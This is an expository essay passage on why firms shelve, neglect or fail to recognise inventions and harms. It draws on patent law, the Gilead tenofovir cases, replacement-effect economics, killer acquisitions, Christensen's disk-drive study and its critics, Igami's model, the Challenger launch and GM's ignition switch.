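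Under section 271(d)(4) of the Patent Act, patent owners may refuse to use or license a patent without losing their remedies against infringers or becoming guilty of misuse. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that an owner who proves infringement is not automatically entitled to an injunction, so a court may sometimes let the infringer keep selling and pay the owner. The freedom not to use a patent applies only to an owner acting alone. Saunders and Levine mention an antitrust suit that accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay patented pollution controls. The parties settled it in 1973 without a trial.

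Fraud law is about deception, and a company can shelve an invention without deceiving anyone. The heater company's customers bought a heater that worked as described on the box, apart from the carbon monoxide. They might have preferred the electric wall panel, but the company told them nothing false about the heater. It also didn't hide how the panel works, because a granted patent is a public document. With the chemist's report, however, the customers were wrong about the product they were buying, and the company knew it.

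A recent dispute over two HIV drugs shows why this difference matters. In 2001 Gilead Sciences began selling tenofovir disoproxil fumarate, or TDF, which can damage the kidneys and bones. The company was also studying a related compound, tenofovir alafenamide fumarate, or TAF, as a possible backup. In a two-week trial, twenty patients took TAF and ten took TDF. Gilead stopped work on TAF in 2004, saying that TAF did not look different enough from TDF. It resumed work in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF was due to expire.

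Roughly 23,000 people sued Gilead, alleging that it had known TAF was safer and had held it back to protect its sales of TDF. According to the law firm Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026), the plaintiffs conceded that TDF was not defective and that Gilead had adequately disclosed its side effects. They still accused the company of negligence and fraudulent concealment. The concealment claim failed because Gilead had no duty to tell patients about a drug they could not yet get, according to Justia's summary of the 2024 appeal, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*.

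The appeal court let the negligence claim continue, but the California Supreme Court rejected it in August 2026, in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. The majority held that a drug company owes users of a sound drug no duty of care over whether or when to release a possibly safer one that has not been through large-scale trials. They did not believe a small early trial could establish that one drug was safer than another. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials are approved, and Gilead had estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. The judges also worried that companies would stop studying backup drugs if a promising early result could lead to a lawsuit. A duty to disclose every safety test can discourage testing in the same way.

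The ruling does not settle why Gilead stopped. Gilead said that if TAF had been clearly better, it would have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. Because the trial had not shown that, Gilead argued, TAF would only have taken sales from TDF. Both sides therefore agreed that cannibalisation mattered, but they disagreed about whether TAF was better. The plaintiffs thought it was and that Gilead feared it for that reason, while Gilead said it saw no reason to hurry with a drug that was no improvement. The ruling also does not decide the harder case of a company that has finished the large trials, knows that its new drug is safer and still keeps it off the market.

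### Why an incumbent may want to own a product it will not sell

Gilead's reasoning about revenue illustrates Arrow's replacement effect, in which a company has less incentive to innovate because it already has profits to lose. A small example shows how this effect can lead a company to shelve an invention, and when it will not.

Suppose an incumbent will earn 100 from its current product over the next few years. It has a patent on a better product, which would raise its earnings to 110 but cost 20 to launch. If a rival launched the new product instead, the incumbent would earn only 50. The rival would earn 40 and pay the same launch cost.

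| What happens | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches it | 110 − 20 = 90 | 0 |
| The rival launches it | 50 | 40 − 20 = 20 |

Launching the product would raise the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 110, but the launch costs 20, so the incumbent would end up with 90. This is true even though the product is good enough to sell and buyers might much prefer it. The incumbent would launch a product that raised its earnings to 130, because it would have 110 left after the launch cost. In this example, it shelves any product that would bring its total earnings, before the launch cost, to less than 120.

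An incumbent that does not sell the product may also refuse to sell the patent to a company that would. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent has a strong reason to keep the patent, or to get it before anyone else does. In the example, the incumbent earns 100 if it has exclusive rights and 50 if the rival gets them, so the rights are worth 50 to it. They are worth at most 20 to the rival. If an independent inventor put the patent up for sale, the incumbent could offer 30, outbid the rival and leave the patent unused.

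The incumbent can outbid the rival because competition reduces the total profit. One seller earns 100, but two sellers earn 70 between them after the launch cost. Much of the difference goes to buyers through lower prices, but buyers do not bid in the auction. The incumbent also refuses to grant a licence because the rival could pay at most 20 for one, less than the 50 the incumbent would lose.

Arrow's argument and Gilbert and Newbery's address different questions, although they are sometimes presented as opposites. An incumbent can have less reason than a newcomer to sell a new product but more reason to own it, and together these incentives make shelving the product profitable.

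The incumbent's calculation changes if the rival might launch something similar without its permission, perhaps by designing around the patent. Let *p* be the chance of this. If the incumbent shelves its product, it can expect 100(1 − *p*) + 50*p*, or 100 − 50*p*. If it launches first and this keeps the rival out, it gets 90. The two are equal when *p* is 20%. Above that, launching is more profitable, so the incumbent should launch even though it would prefer that nobody did.

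The 20% figure depends heavily on the assumption that launching first keeps the rival out. If the rival were just as likely to arrive either way, and an incumbent selling the new product would earn 80 before its launch cost once the rival arrived, launching would leave the incumbent better off only if the chance of a rival exceeded 50%. If it would earn 70 or less, launching would never leave it better off. An outside threat therefore gives an incumbent a reason to launch its invention only if launching helps keep the rival out or reduces the losses the rival would cause.

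The argument suggests that shelving is most tempting when existing profits are large, the new product would add little to them and the patents are hard to get around. It should become less tempting as the old product's patent nears expiry, because generic copies will soon take those profits anyway. That fits the plaintiffs' account of Gilead's timing, but it also fits an innocent company that sees less to lose by trying again. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) builds a fuller model on the same two incentives and also finds that present or future competition makes an incumbent less inclined to end a competing project. The paper cites Rebecca Henderson's work on chip-making equipment and Mitsuru Igami's on disk drives as evidence that cannibalisation makes incumbents reluctant to innovate, although being reluctant to innovate is different from shelving an invention.

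### How much non-use is shelving?

Shelving an invention can be profitable, but it may still be rare. Saunders and Levine looked for cases in court records, histories, journal articles and other reports. They found forty documented cases, set aside some that concerned related matters, and reviewed twenty carefully. They had hoped to build a model to predict when companies suppress inventions, but gave up because the cases depended on dozens of factors, from incompetent patent owners to the cost of existing factories. They had also expected companies to suppress radical inventions more than routine ones, but found no such pattern.

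Saunders and Levine show that the tactics vary. Some companies leave a patent unused, while others buy the competitor, take an exclusive licence and do nothing with it, or file baseless lawsuits. But they did not assess whether the inventions were any good or check whether someone sold them elsewhere, so their article can treat AT&T's magnetic recording, Liggett's "safer" cigarette and the Pogue carburettor, with its supposed 200 miles per gallon, as examples of the same thing. Because they looked for reported suppression, their collection also cannot be used to estimate what share of unused inventions companies have deliberately shelved.

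Some historical examples may not be suppression. In *Are Patents used to Suppress Useful Technology?*, Howells (2005) re-examined the cases behind two influential papers, one by Richard Dunford and one by Robert Merges and Richard Nelson. The cases include the early radio patents, the Selden patent on the motor car, Edison's carbon filament and the Wright brothers' method of warping a wing. Howells concluded that most claims of deliberate suppression rest on a misreading of the history.

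Howells compares a patent to a mining claim, which gives its owner time to develop a prospect without others digging in the same place. Patents are meant to keep others out, so a critic has to show that a patent slowed innovation in some further way. In radio, different owners held patents that anyone making a radio needed. This caused a lot of conflict, but that could happen without anyone hiding a better radio. Howells blames such conflicts on unusual problems in how patent offices and courts ran the system.

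His review is a good reason to distrust lists of suppressed inventions, particularly since Saunders and Levine used Dunford's article to find leads. It is less useful for judging a single company, because the heater company could have shelved its wall panel even if heating technology as a whole advanced just as quickly without it. Neither a review of famous disputes nor a collection of alleged suppressions can show how often suppression happens.

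Surveys of inventors come closer. In *Win, lose or draw?*, Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) asked American inventors what had happened to particular inventions that their employers had patented in the United States and applied to patent in Europe and Japan. Such inventions tend to be more valuable, since companies seldom pay for three applications to protect a trivial idea. The survey covered 1,618 company patents whose outcome was known. Four to seven years after applying, companies had commercialised 55% of them and left the other 721 unused.

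The inventors gave reasons for 625 of the unused patents and could choose more than one. The most common reason, given for 48%, was that the company was still exploring the commercial possibilities. For about 30%, the technology or the market had changed and made the invention less valuable. About a third of the patents served to block other firms, and nearly a quarter to stop competitors from inventing around another patent. At least one of these two pre-emptive purposes applied to 240 of the 625, or 38%.

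Only 35 of the 240 patents were unused for purely pre-emptive reasons, so it would be a mistake to call all 240 shelved. Those 35 make up about 6% of the unused patents, or between 2% and 3% of all the patents in the survey. For another 111, the inventors also gave a reason that Walsh and colleagues class as failure, such as a low technical level or a lack of interest from possible licensees. For the remaining 94, the company still saw some prospect of using the invention or was using it in research.

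If we exclude the failures but keep the patents with prospects, 129 remain, or 21% of the unused patents. Shelving therefore probably accounts for between 6% and 21% of non-use in this survey, with 38% as a generous upper limit. Even the 6% may include patents that were not shelved, because the inventors did not have to say whether the invention would have threatened existing sales or whether anyone had asked for a licence. In the 1940s du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon to protect the original. It could hardly have sold them all, and some were presumably worse than nylon.

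European surveys suggest more blocking. In an earlier one, companies had left about 36% of granted patents unused, and had taken out roughly half of those for strategic blocking. Torrisi and colleagues later surveyed inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States about 22,567 European patent applications. But Walsh and colleagues point out that both surveys asked why the company had applied for the patent, not why it had left the invention unused. Companies' plans can change after they apply. In the American survey, companies had strong pre-emptive motives for 487 patents when they applied, but they went on to use 59% of them commercially. One half is therefore probably too high an estimate of shelving.

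Walsh and colleagues also found that pre-emptive non-use was more common, relative to commercial use, in large firms and where competition was stronger. This seems to conflict with Saunders and Levine's suspicion that concentrated markets encourage shelving, but a company without competitors has nobody to block. The incentive to shelve may be greatest for a company that has high profits and a competitor trying to enter its market.

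### Buying a competing drug and ending it

An inventor may not know why managers dropped a project, and managers may not say. Cunningham and colleagues studied shelving without relying on either's account, by following more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades, including projects that changed hands. Unlike the heater company's wall panel, these inventions usually came from outside the company that ended them, but the buyer has the same reason to stop them.

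The study takes its name from deals in which an incumbent buys a company to discontinue that company's project. It gives the example of Questcor, which sold Acthar, a drug for rare conditions including infantile spasms. Acthar had no competitor in its class. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Questcor did this to protect its monopoly.

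To look for the same pattern across the industry, the researchers called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. Projects bought in overlapping acquisitions were 23.4% less likely to continue afterward than projects bought in other acquisitions. Before the acquisitions, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted, which looks more like a decision than neglect.

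The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent still had a long time to run, as the argument about incentives would predict. Overlapping deals, in which the target's drug competed with the buyer's, also clustered just below the value at which a company had to notify the antitrust authorities, while other deals did not. It is hard to see why buyers with innocent plans would stay below the threshold only in overlapping deals.

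Buyers could have had other reasons for stopping the projects, and the researchers tested several:

- A buyer might keep the best of several drugs and drop the rest, but the result also held for companies that had only one drug.
- It might want the technology or the scientists. The buyers' later drugs showed no sign of using the acquired chemistry, however, and only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer.
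- It might have bought a failing project cheaply to salvage something from it, but overlapping projects had neither slowed down beforehand nor sold for less on average.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They are more cautious about the harm to society, because the prospect of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start drug projects, even if it also draws them towards drugs that an incumbent would want to suppress.

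*“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, calls the evidence strong but only suggestive. One of its objections is that ending a project early matters only if the drug would have reached the market. A buyer that already sells a similar drug may be better at spotting drugs that would fail, so it could stop more projects and still bring just as many drugs to patients. The result for single-drug companies does not fully answer this objection, because a buyer can still judge one drug well or badly.

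The consultancy also notes that only about 20% of acquired projects show any continued development, whoever buys them. This allows a rough estimate of how much of the non-use is shelving. If 20 of every 100 projects would continue under a buyer with no competing drug, a 23.4% reduction means about 15 would continue under a buyer that has one. Of the 85 or so that stop, about 5 (6%) stop because the buyer has a competing drug, and the other 80 would have stopped anyway.

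## Failing to respond to a change in the market

Most abandoned drug projects would have ended under any owner, but Christensen was interested in inventions that worked. In his 1997 book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*, he argued that well-run companies often pass over such inventions, even when their own engineers have built them, and then lose their market to firms that adopt them. His main evidence came from the makers of computer hard disk drives.

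### The drive Seagate had already built

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the disks inside hard drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Mainframe computers used the 14-inch drives, smaller office machines called minicomputers used the 8-inch ones, and desktop computers used the 5.25-inch ones. A new, smaller drive usually held less data than the drives already on sale, so the established makers' customers had little use for it.

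Seagate Technology led the market for 5.25-inch disk drives. By early 1985 its engineers had a working 3.5-inch drive, and they built about eighty prototypes before anyone asked senior managers to approve the project. Seagate's marketing staff showed the prototypes to existing customers, mainly IBM and other desktop computer makers. Those customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes in their next machines, and the new drive held 20. Their computers already had a slot for a 5.25-inch drive, so they gained nothing from a smaller one.

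Seagate's marketing staff forecast sales of less than $50 million for the 3.5-inch drive, because few people had laptops yet. Seagate was looking for a successor to a product that brought in $300 million a year. Forecasters expected the market for larger-capacity 5.25-inch drives to reach $500 million by 1987, and companies selling those drives earned gross margins of 35 to 40%. That would mean $175 million to $200 million in gross profit across the market, compared with $20 million at most from the 3.5-inch drive, even at the same margin. Seagate's executives cancelled the 3.5-inch project and spent the money on better 5.25-inch drives.

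Some of Seagate's employees left and joined people from another drive maker to found Conner Peripherals. Conner began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mostly to Compaq, which put them in portable computers and small desktop machines. Conner took in $113 million in its first year.

The small drive was also improving faster than desktop users' needs were growing. Christensen estimated that the capacity desktop users wanted rose by about 25% a year, while newcomers improved their drives by about 50% a year. The ratio of the drive's capacity to the capacity users wanted therefore grew by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2, each year. At that rate, a drive with half the capacity users want catches up in about 3.8 years (1.2^3.8 ≈ 2). The 3.5-inch drive held 20 megabytes in early 1985, when desktop users wanted 40, so it would have been good enough for desktop computers by late 1988.

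In Christensen's data, the crossing came in 1988, the same year Seagate finally began selling a 3.5-inch drive. By 1991 Seagate had sold almost none of these drives to laptop makers. Its buyers were still desktop manufacturers, some of whom mounted the small drive in a frame to fit the old slot.

Christensen interviewed more than eighty managers and found much the same sequence at other companies, though not always with a clear decision. Managers at Control Data, the leading maker of 14-inch drives, approved an 8-inch drive but kept moving its engineers to problems with 14-inch drives for more important customers. The 8-inch drive came out nearly three years after the newcomers' drives and never won 1% of the minicomputer market.

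These companies led the industry in difficult and expensive improvements to the parts inside a drive, as long as their customers wanted them. In a 1996 paper, Christensen and Bower argued that companies give resources to programs for powerful customers, while projects for technologies that don't yet have customers languish.

Seagate's engineers had built the drive, its marketing staff had tested it on customers and its executives had compared the forecasts, so "blindness" is a poor description of what Christensen thought had gone wrong. The company was right about what IBM wanted. Its mistake was to ask only existing customers about a product that would sell first to other people, and to underestimate how soon the existing customers would want it too. Christensen writes that established firms lack "downward vision", but in his account they overlook the small market because they pay such close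 attention to the large one. A manager who had ignored IBM in 1985 to chase laptop makers would have struggled to defend the decision.

### Wrong beliefs, missing skills and better uses for the money

Seagate was able to make the new, smaller drive but chose to spend the money on something else. Other companies lose their markets because their managers misunderstand the change or their engineers cannot make a good version of the new product. A larger budget might have saved Seagate's drive, but it would not correct a manager's mistaken belief or give engineers knowledge they lack.

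Polaroid is a better example of managers misreading a change than Kodak, the more popular one. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid to study how managers' understanding of their business affects what a company looks for and learns to do. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) found that Kodak sustained its spending on digital technology, and found limited evidence of inertia there.

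Polaroid sold its instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on film. It had great faith in research and began investing in digital imaging in the early 1980s. Gavetti retells the story in the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. The digital group first tried to build a camera that would print its own pictures, but the technology was not ready, so it turned to an ordinary digital camera. By 1993 it had a working megapixel prototype for consumers, arguably the first of its kind.

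Polaroid's senior managers believed that the profit in photography came from film, paper and chemicals, and a digital camera needed no film. The digital group thought digital cameras were the future and cared little how they fitted the old business model. The managers won, and the group had to work on a digital X-ray machine, which failed. The company went bankrupt in 2001.

Polaroid's managers knew that digital photography was coming and had paid for research into it. According to Gavetti, they could not picture a photography company that made money without selling film. Polaroid did sell digital cameras, but it started late and aimed at a small market. In March 1996 it launched a $2,995 model for estate agents, advertising photographers and other professionals, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Polaroid Targets New Niche*.

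Belief may not have been the cause. Digital cameras would have taken sales from film, so managers who foresaw the future accurately might also have hesitated. If Polaroid's managers doubted that cameras alone would be profitable, they may have been partly right. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), point out that Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology in coatings, cosmetics and document processing. Its digital cameras barely covered their operating costs. The Polaroid managers' belief did much more damage by keeping the company dependent on film.

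The best evidence of missing skills comes from photolithographic aligners, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied changes that leave a product's main parts largely the same but alter how they work together. Such a change can look trivial. But companies usually divide their engineers into groups that match the product's parts, and each group learns from experience what it needs to tell the others. When the connections between the parts change, those habits become misleading, and the company has trouble recognising the problem.

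One company in their study, Kasper Instruments, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines, the mask that carries the pattern touches the wafer, which damages both. Holding the mask slightly away from the wafer prevents the damage, but the machine must then control the gap very precisely. Kasper sold an aligner that could work this way, but its engineers treated it as a contact aligner with an extra feature and did not redesign the rest of the machine. When customers complained of poor results, the engineers blamed the customers' processing. They later examined a much better machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of theirs.

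Kasper's engineers had the rival machine in front of them but did not understand why it was better. Their extensive knowledge of contact aligners probably made the mistake easier to make. Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) calls the aligners a relatively pure example of supply-side disruption, in which companies change how they put a product together. It contrasts this with Christensen's kind of disruption, in which mainstream customers at first reject the new product.

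An incumbent that loses its market to a new technology may have spent too little on it, or spent enough and got poor results. The replacement effect gave economists reason to expect low spending, while scholars of organisations expected inertia and poor results. In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) returned to the aligner industry to separate the two explanations by examining both how much firms invested in research and how productive it was.

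Suppose a newcomer spends 10 units on a new aligner and wins 20% of the market. One incumbent spends 5 and wins 10%. It gets as much for its money as the newcomer, so its problem is underinvestment. Another incumbent spends 10 and wins only 5%. It invested as much as the newcomer but won a quarter of the market share, which is what Henderson means by incompetence. Someone who looked only at market shares might blame weak incentives for both incumbents' failures. Henderson warned that testing the economic theory alone gives spurious or noisy results if organisational problems also matter.

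Both explanations were partly right. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as the economists expected. When they attempted radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since a company that expects poor results from a project has good reason to spend less on it.

Missing skills explain the disk drive case much less well than the aligner case. When the established drive makers finally launched smaller drives, these performed as well as the newcomers'. Christensen suggested that this differed from Henderson's findings because the successful newcomers in aligners had developed their expertise in other markets, while most of the new drive companies consisted of people who had left the old ones. Conner's founders knew roughly what Seagate's engineers knew, but they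 had different customers and no $300 million product to replace.

### How well does the theory hold up?

Christensen later applied the theory far beyond disk drives. King and Baatartogtokh took 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and consulted at least one expert on each. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation. They asked about four conditions they considered essential to the theory.

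| Condition | Cases where the experts doubted it | An example of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) | Local butchers had used the same tools and methods for decades before large meatpackers replaced them |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) | Surgery before endoscopy was hardly too safe for patients |
| Established companies could have responded | 30 (39%) | Postal services had neither the skills nor the freedom to compete with AOL's email |
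| Established companies floundered as a result | 29 (38%) | Department stores and catalogue sales existed side by side |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. That is a poor result for a theory tested on examples its own proponents chose. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes other causes. American steelmakers had promised pensions and health care they could not afford once foreign competition arrived. In at least 30% of the cases, so many newcomers entered a market that some were likely to find a better business model than the few incumbents, even if the incumbents were just as alert.

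However, the 9% is easy to misuse because it depends mainly on the second condition, which alone rules out 60 cases. Whether customers had more than they needed matters to Christensen's theory, but less to the question of why a company did nothing with an invention it could have used. The useful cases for that question are those where an established company could have responded but floundered anyway. The experts accepted that the company could have responded in 47 cases and that it floundered in 48. Since there are only 77 cases, both must be true of at least 18 (47 + 48 − 77), nearly a quarter of the total, and could be true of as many as 47. Unlike Seagate, these companies may not have had the invention in a laboratory, and some may have been sensible to leave a market that was becoming unprofitable.

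Christensen's theory also led him to some bad predictions. He and Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives as they had ignored earlier sizes. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Marks was right, as manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives but still make larger ones. Seagate's executives had also judged a small drive a poor use of money, and they would probably look as shrewd as Marks if laptops had failed.

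The historian Jill Lepore made a different objection in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued that Christensen had picked his cases to suit the theory and stopped their histories too early. Seagate, one of his examples of a victim of disruption, was the largest disk-drive maker when his book appeared in 1997. Many of the newcomers he admired had disappeared by then. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts agreed with Christensen that Seagate had overlooked the value of 3.5-inch drives, but said that it lost its lead only temporarily and that drive makers usually responded well to such threats.

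Christensen replied in interviews that Lepore had ignored his later work, which he thought had already dealt with her points. He shared her irritation at how people used the word "disruption", and said they twisted the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Christensen et al. (2018) still complained that many people misunderstood the theory's core concepts. He had earlier dismissed unfavourable statistical tests as too blunt and said that careful case studies would support him. King and Baatartogtokh examined his cases for that reason, so this defence does little to answer their results.

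Lepore's objection is strong against the claim that disruption destroys great companies. It is weaker against Christensen's account of Seagate's decision in 1985, because a company can pass over a good product, lose several years of sales and recover. Scholars have also not agreed on what counts as disruption. Konno (2026) closely examined 149 documents on the subject and proposed another definition.

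### How much of the delay was calculated?

Christensen did not think fear of cannibalisation explained the disk-drive cases. Seagate sold to desktop manufacturers, so in 1985 it could have sold 3.5-inch drives to laptop makers without losing existing sales. But if a company waits until the new drive is good enough for its old customers, the new drive does replace the old one, and Christensen wrote that the fear has by then become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

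*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) re-examined the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, using industry records from 1981 to 1998, and came to a different conclusion. Across several changes of drive size, only about half of the established makers ever adopted the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami wanted to know how much of this gap came from cannibalisation and how much from differences in cost. A third influence, which economists call pre-emption, should have pushed incumbents to adopt sooner, because launching early may discourage rivals from entering.

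No records can show what Seagate would have done without 5.25-inch drives to protect, so Igami built a model of the industry. An early version of the paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), explains the method in detail. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and from this how much each company would earn with any given number of competitors. Igami then looked for the adoption costs that best explained when companies had launched the new drive, waited or left the market. With these estimates, Igami could rerun the industry's history with one of the three influences removed.

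To remove cannibalisation, Igami modelled each incumbent as two independent companies. One sold old drives, while the other could launch the new drive without reducing its own sales of old ones. The new companies adopted the 3.5-inch drive much more readily than the real incumbents had. In the published paper, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers.

In the 2013 draft, Igami also found that without pre-emption the incumbents would have fallen further behind, with a gap 59% wider. Higher costs did not hold them back, since adopting the new drive cost an incumbent 1.99 in the model's units and a newcomer 4.60. Igami concluded that much of what researchers had called organisational inertia might be cannibalisation.

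Igami points out that the costs are not directly comparable, because a newcomer's 4.60 includes the cost of entering the industry. The newcomer could recover 4.00 of that by leaving again, so innovation itself may have cost only 0.60. Newcomers may therefore have been better at innovating, even though incumbents had the lower total cost. This means Henderson's explanation remains possible, although the model cannot show what the incumbents were bad at.

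A larger problem with using the 57% against Christensen is that Igami assumed every company correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would change. He accepted this simplification because incumbents and newcomers would share the same expectations, so it should not distort the comparison between them. But Christensen argues that their expectations differed because they were talking to different customers. Seagate's forecast for 3.5-inch drives was under $50 million, but by the time it entered the market in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth. Igami's model leaves out such misjudgements, so it may count some of the delay they caused as an effect of cannibalisation.

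Igami also chose these two sizes because they competed directly in desktop computers. That was true for most of the period, but Conner's first big sales were largely for portable machines, the market where Christensen thought the incumbents missed their chance. So the 57% is probably best read as the share of the delay that protecting existing sales could explain if managers forecast accurately. Even so, it is hard to treat the disk-drive makers as a pure case of companies that misunderstood the future, because some of them probably had good financial reasons to wait. Incumbents may also wait because of what a newcomer does. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant can delay or prevent an incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

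Christensen's preferred remedy does not depend on whether he or Igami is right. According to AcaWiki's *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, he and Bower hinted that an incumbent should develop the new product in a separate unit, which Christensen later recommended openly. IBM had done something like this. Its separate organisations made drives for different classes of computer, and it survived several changes in drive size. A separate unit can look for its own customers, as Christensen wanted. If it is independent enough, it can also ignore what happens to the old product, like the split companies in Igami's model. Its success would therefore not show which problem had held the parent company back.

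If Igami is right, some drive makers delayed to protect existing sales, the same reason the heater company locked up its wall panel. Such a delay is deliberate, although the word "neglect" suggests inattention. It still counts as neglect as defined here, because delaying a product does not keep others from selling it.

Christensen writes that Seagate's executives "shelved" the 3.5-inch drive, using the word in its everyday sense. Seagate put its prototypes away, but a Scottish company, Rodime, had already developed a 3.5-inch drive in 1984, and former Seagate employees at Conner later sold one to Compaq. The decision would have been shelving in the sense of deliberate suppression if Seagate had held a patent on all 3.5-inch drives and refused to license it to Conner to protect its larger drives.

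Igami's draft gives some idea of how much buyers can lose when a company keeps competitors out. In one simulation, a broad patent on the new drives takes the industry by surprise in 1988, and the benefit to buyers between 1981 and 1998 falls from about $128 billion to $68 billion. If companies know about the patent in advance, the benefit falls only to about $110 billion, and society as a whole is very slightly better off over those years because fewer companies pay to develop the same thing. In the real industry, Rodime obtained an American patent covering 3.5-inch drives and sought licence fees from other makers, but a computer maker that wanted such a drive in 1987 could still buy one from Conner.

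## Failing to recognise a harm from evidence already in the company

Seagate lost sales by passing over its small drive, but nobody was hurt. Christensen's theory is about lost markets. It does little to explain why a company overlooks a danger, because customers seldom ask about dangers they have never heard of.

A company can also fail to recognise a harm from evidence it already has, as the heater company did when nobody put its complaint letters and repair records together. The best-known study of how this happens is about a government agency and its contractor.

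### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after take-off, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the history of the decision to launch. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, introduced two ideas that also apply to companies.

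Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from one's own standards because earlier departures did no harm. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints. When engineers found scorched rings after early flights, they looked for the cause and tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty. But the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* notes that people at NASA also had great faith in the backup ring. They could therefore take a scorched ring that had held as proof that the joint tolerated scorching.

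The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96^24, or about 38%.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how an organisation's structure keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, describes knowledge split among groups that tended not to share it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, knew the O-rings best. NASA's booster managers knew what Thiokol told them, and the officials who gave final approval for a launch knew still less. Those officials never heard that Thiokol's engineers had argued the night before against launching.

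The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But the argument that night was mostly about flights with damaged rings, and one of those had taken place in warm weather, so the link with cold looked doubtful. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the flights without damage. It found that all four launches with the joint below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but even the people who worked most closely on the rings had not put them on one graph.

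Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation was that NASA's managers, short of time and money, had knowingly overridden the engineers. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* calls this "amoral calculation", an explanation Vaughan rejected. In her account, the managers had accepted scorched O-rings for years under NASA's own procedures. When the engineers objected at the last minute, the managers asked for data, as they normally did, and the engineers did not have enough to persuade them.

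One objection is that some people had recognised the danger. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. Vaughan's account also allows for schedule pressure. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes her as writing that compromises between cost, schedule and safety were "normal and non-deviant" at NASA. A manager who habitually puts the schedule ahead of safety is still choosing to do so, and a critic could fairly say that Vaughan has only explained why that choice felt respectable.

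Vaughan's explanation fits the years of accepted damage much better than it fits the last night, when the engineers gave an explicit warning. Even then, the managers seem not to have believed them. If so, the managers made a terrible decision, but they weren't hiding a harm they knew of.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In February and March 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled more than two million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. Their ignition switches turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and the power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

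GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. The fullest later account is a statement of facts that GM accepted in a settlement with federal prosecutors, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The two together make it possible to list who held each piece of the evidence:

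| Piece of evidence | Who had it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed | The engineer in charge of it and the supplier | 2001–02 |
| The airbags do not work when the key is in "Accessory" or "Off" | Some GM employees | By 2001 |
| Drivers were switching off moving cars by accident | Engineers, dealers and newspaper reporters | 2004–05 |
| GM had quietly fitted a stiffer switch to new cars | The switch engineer and some colleagues | 2006–07 |
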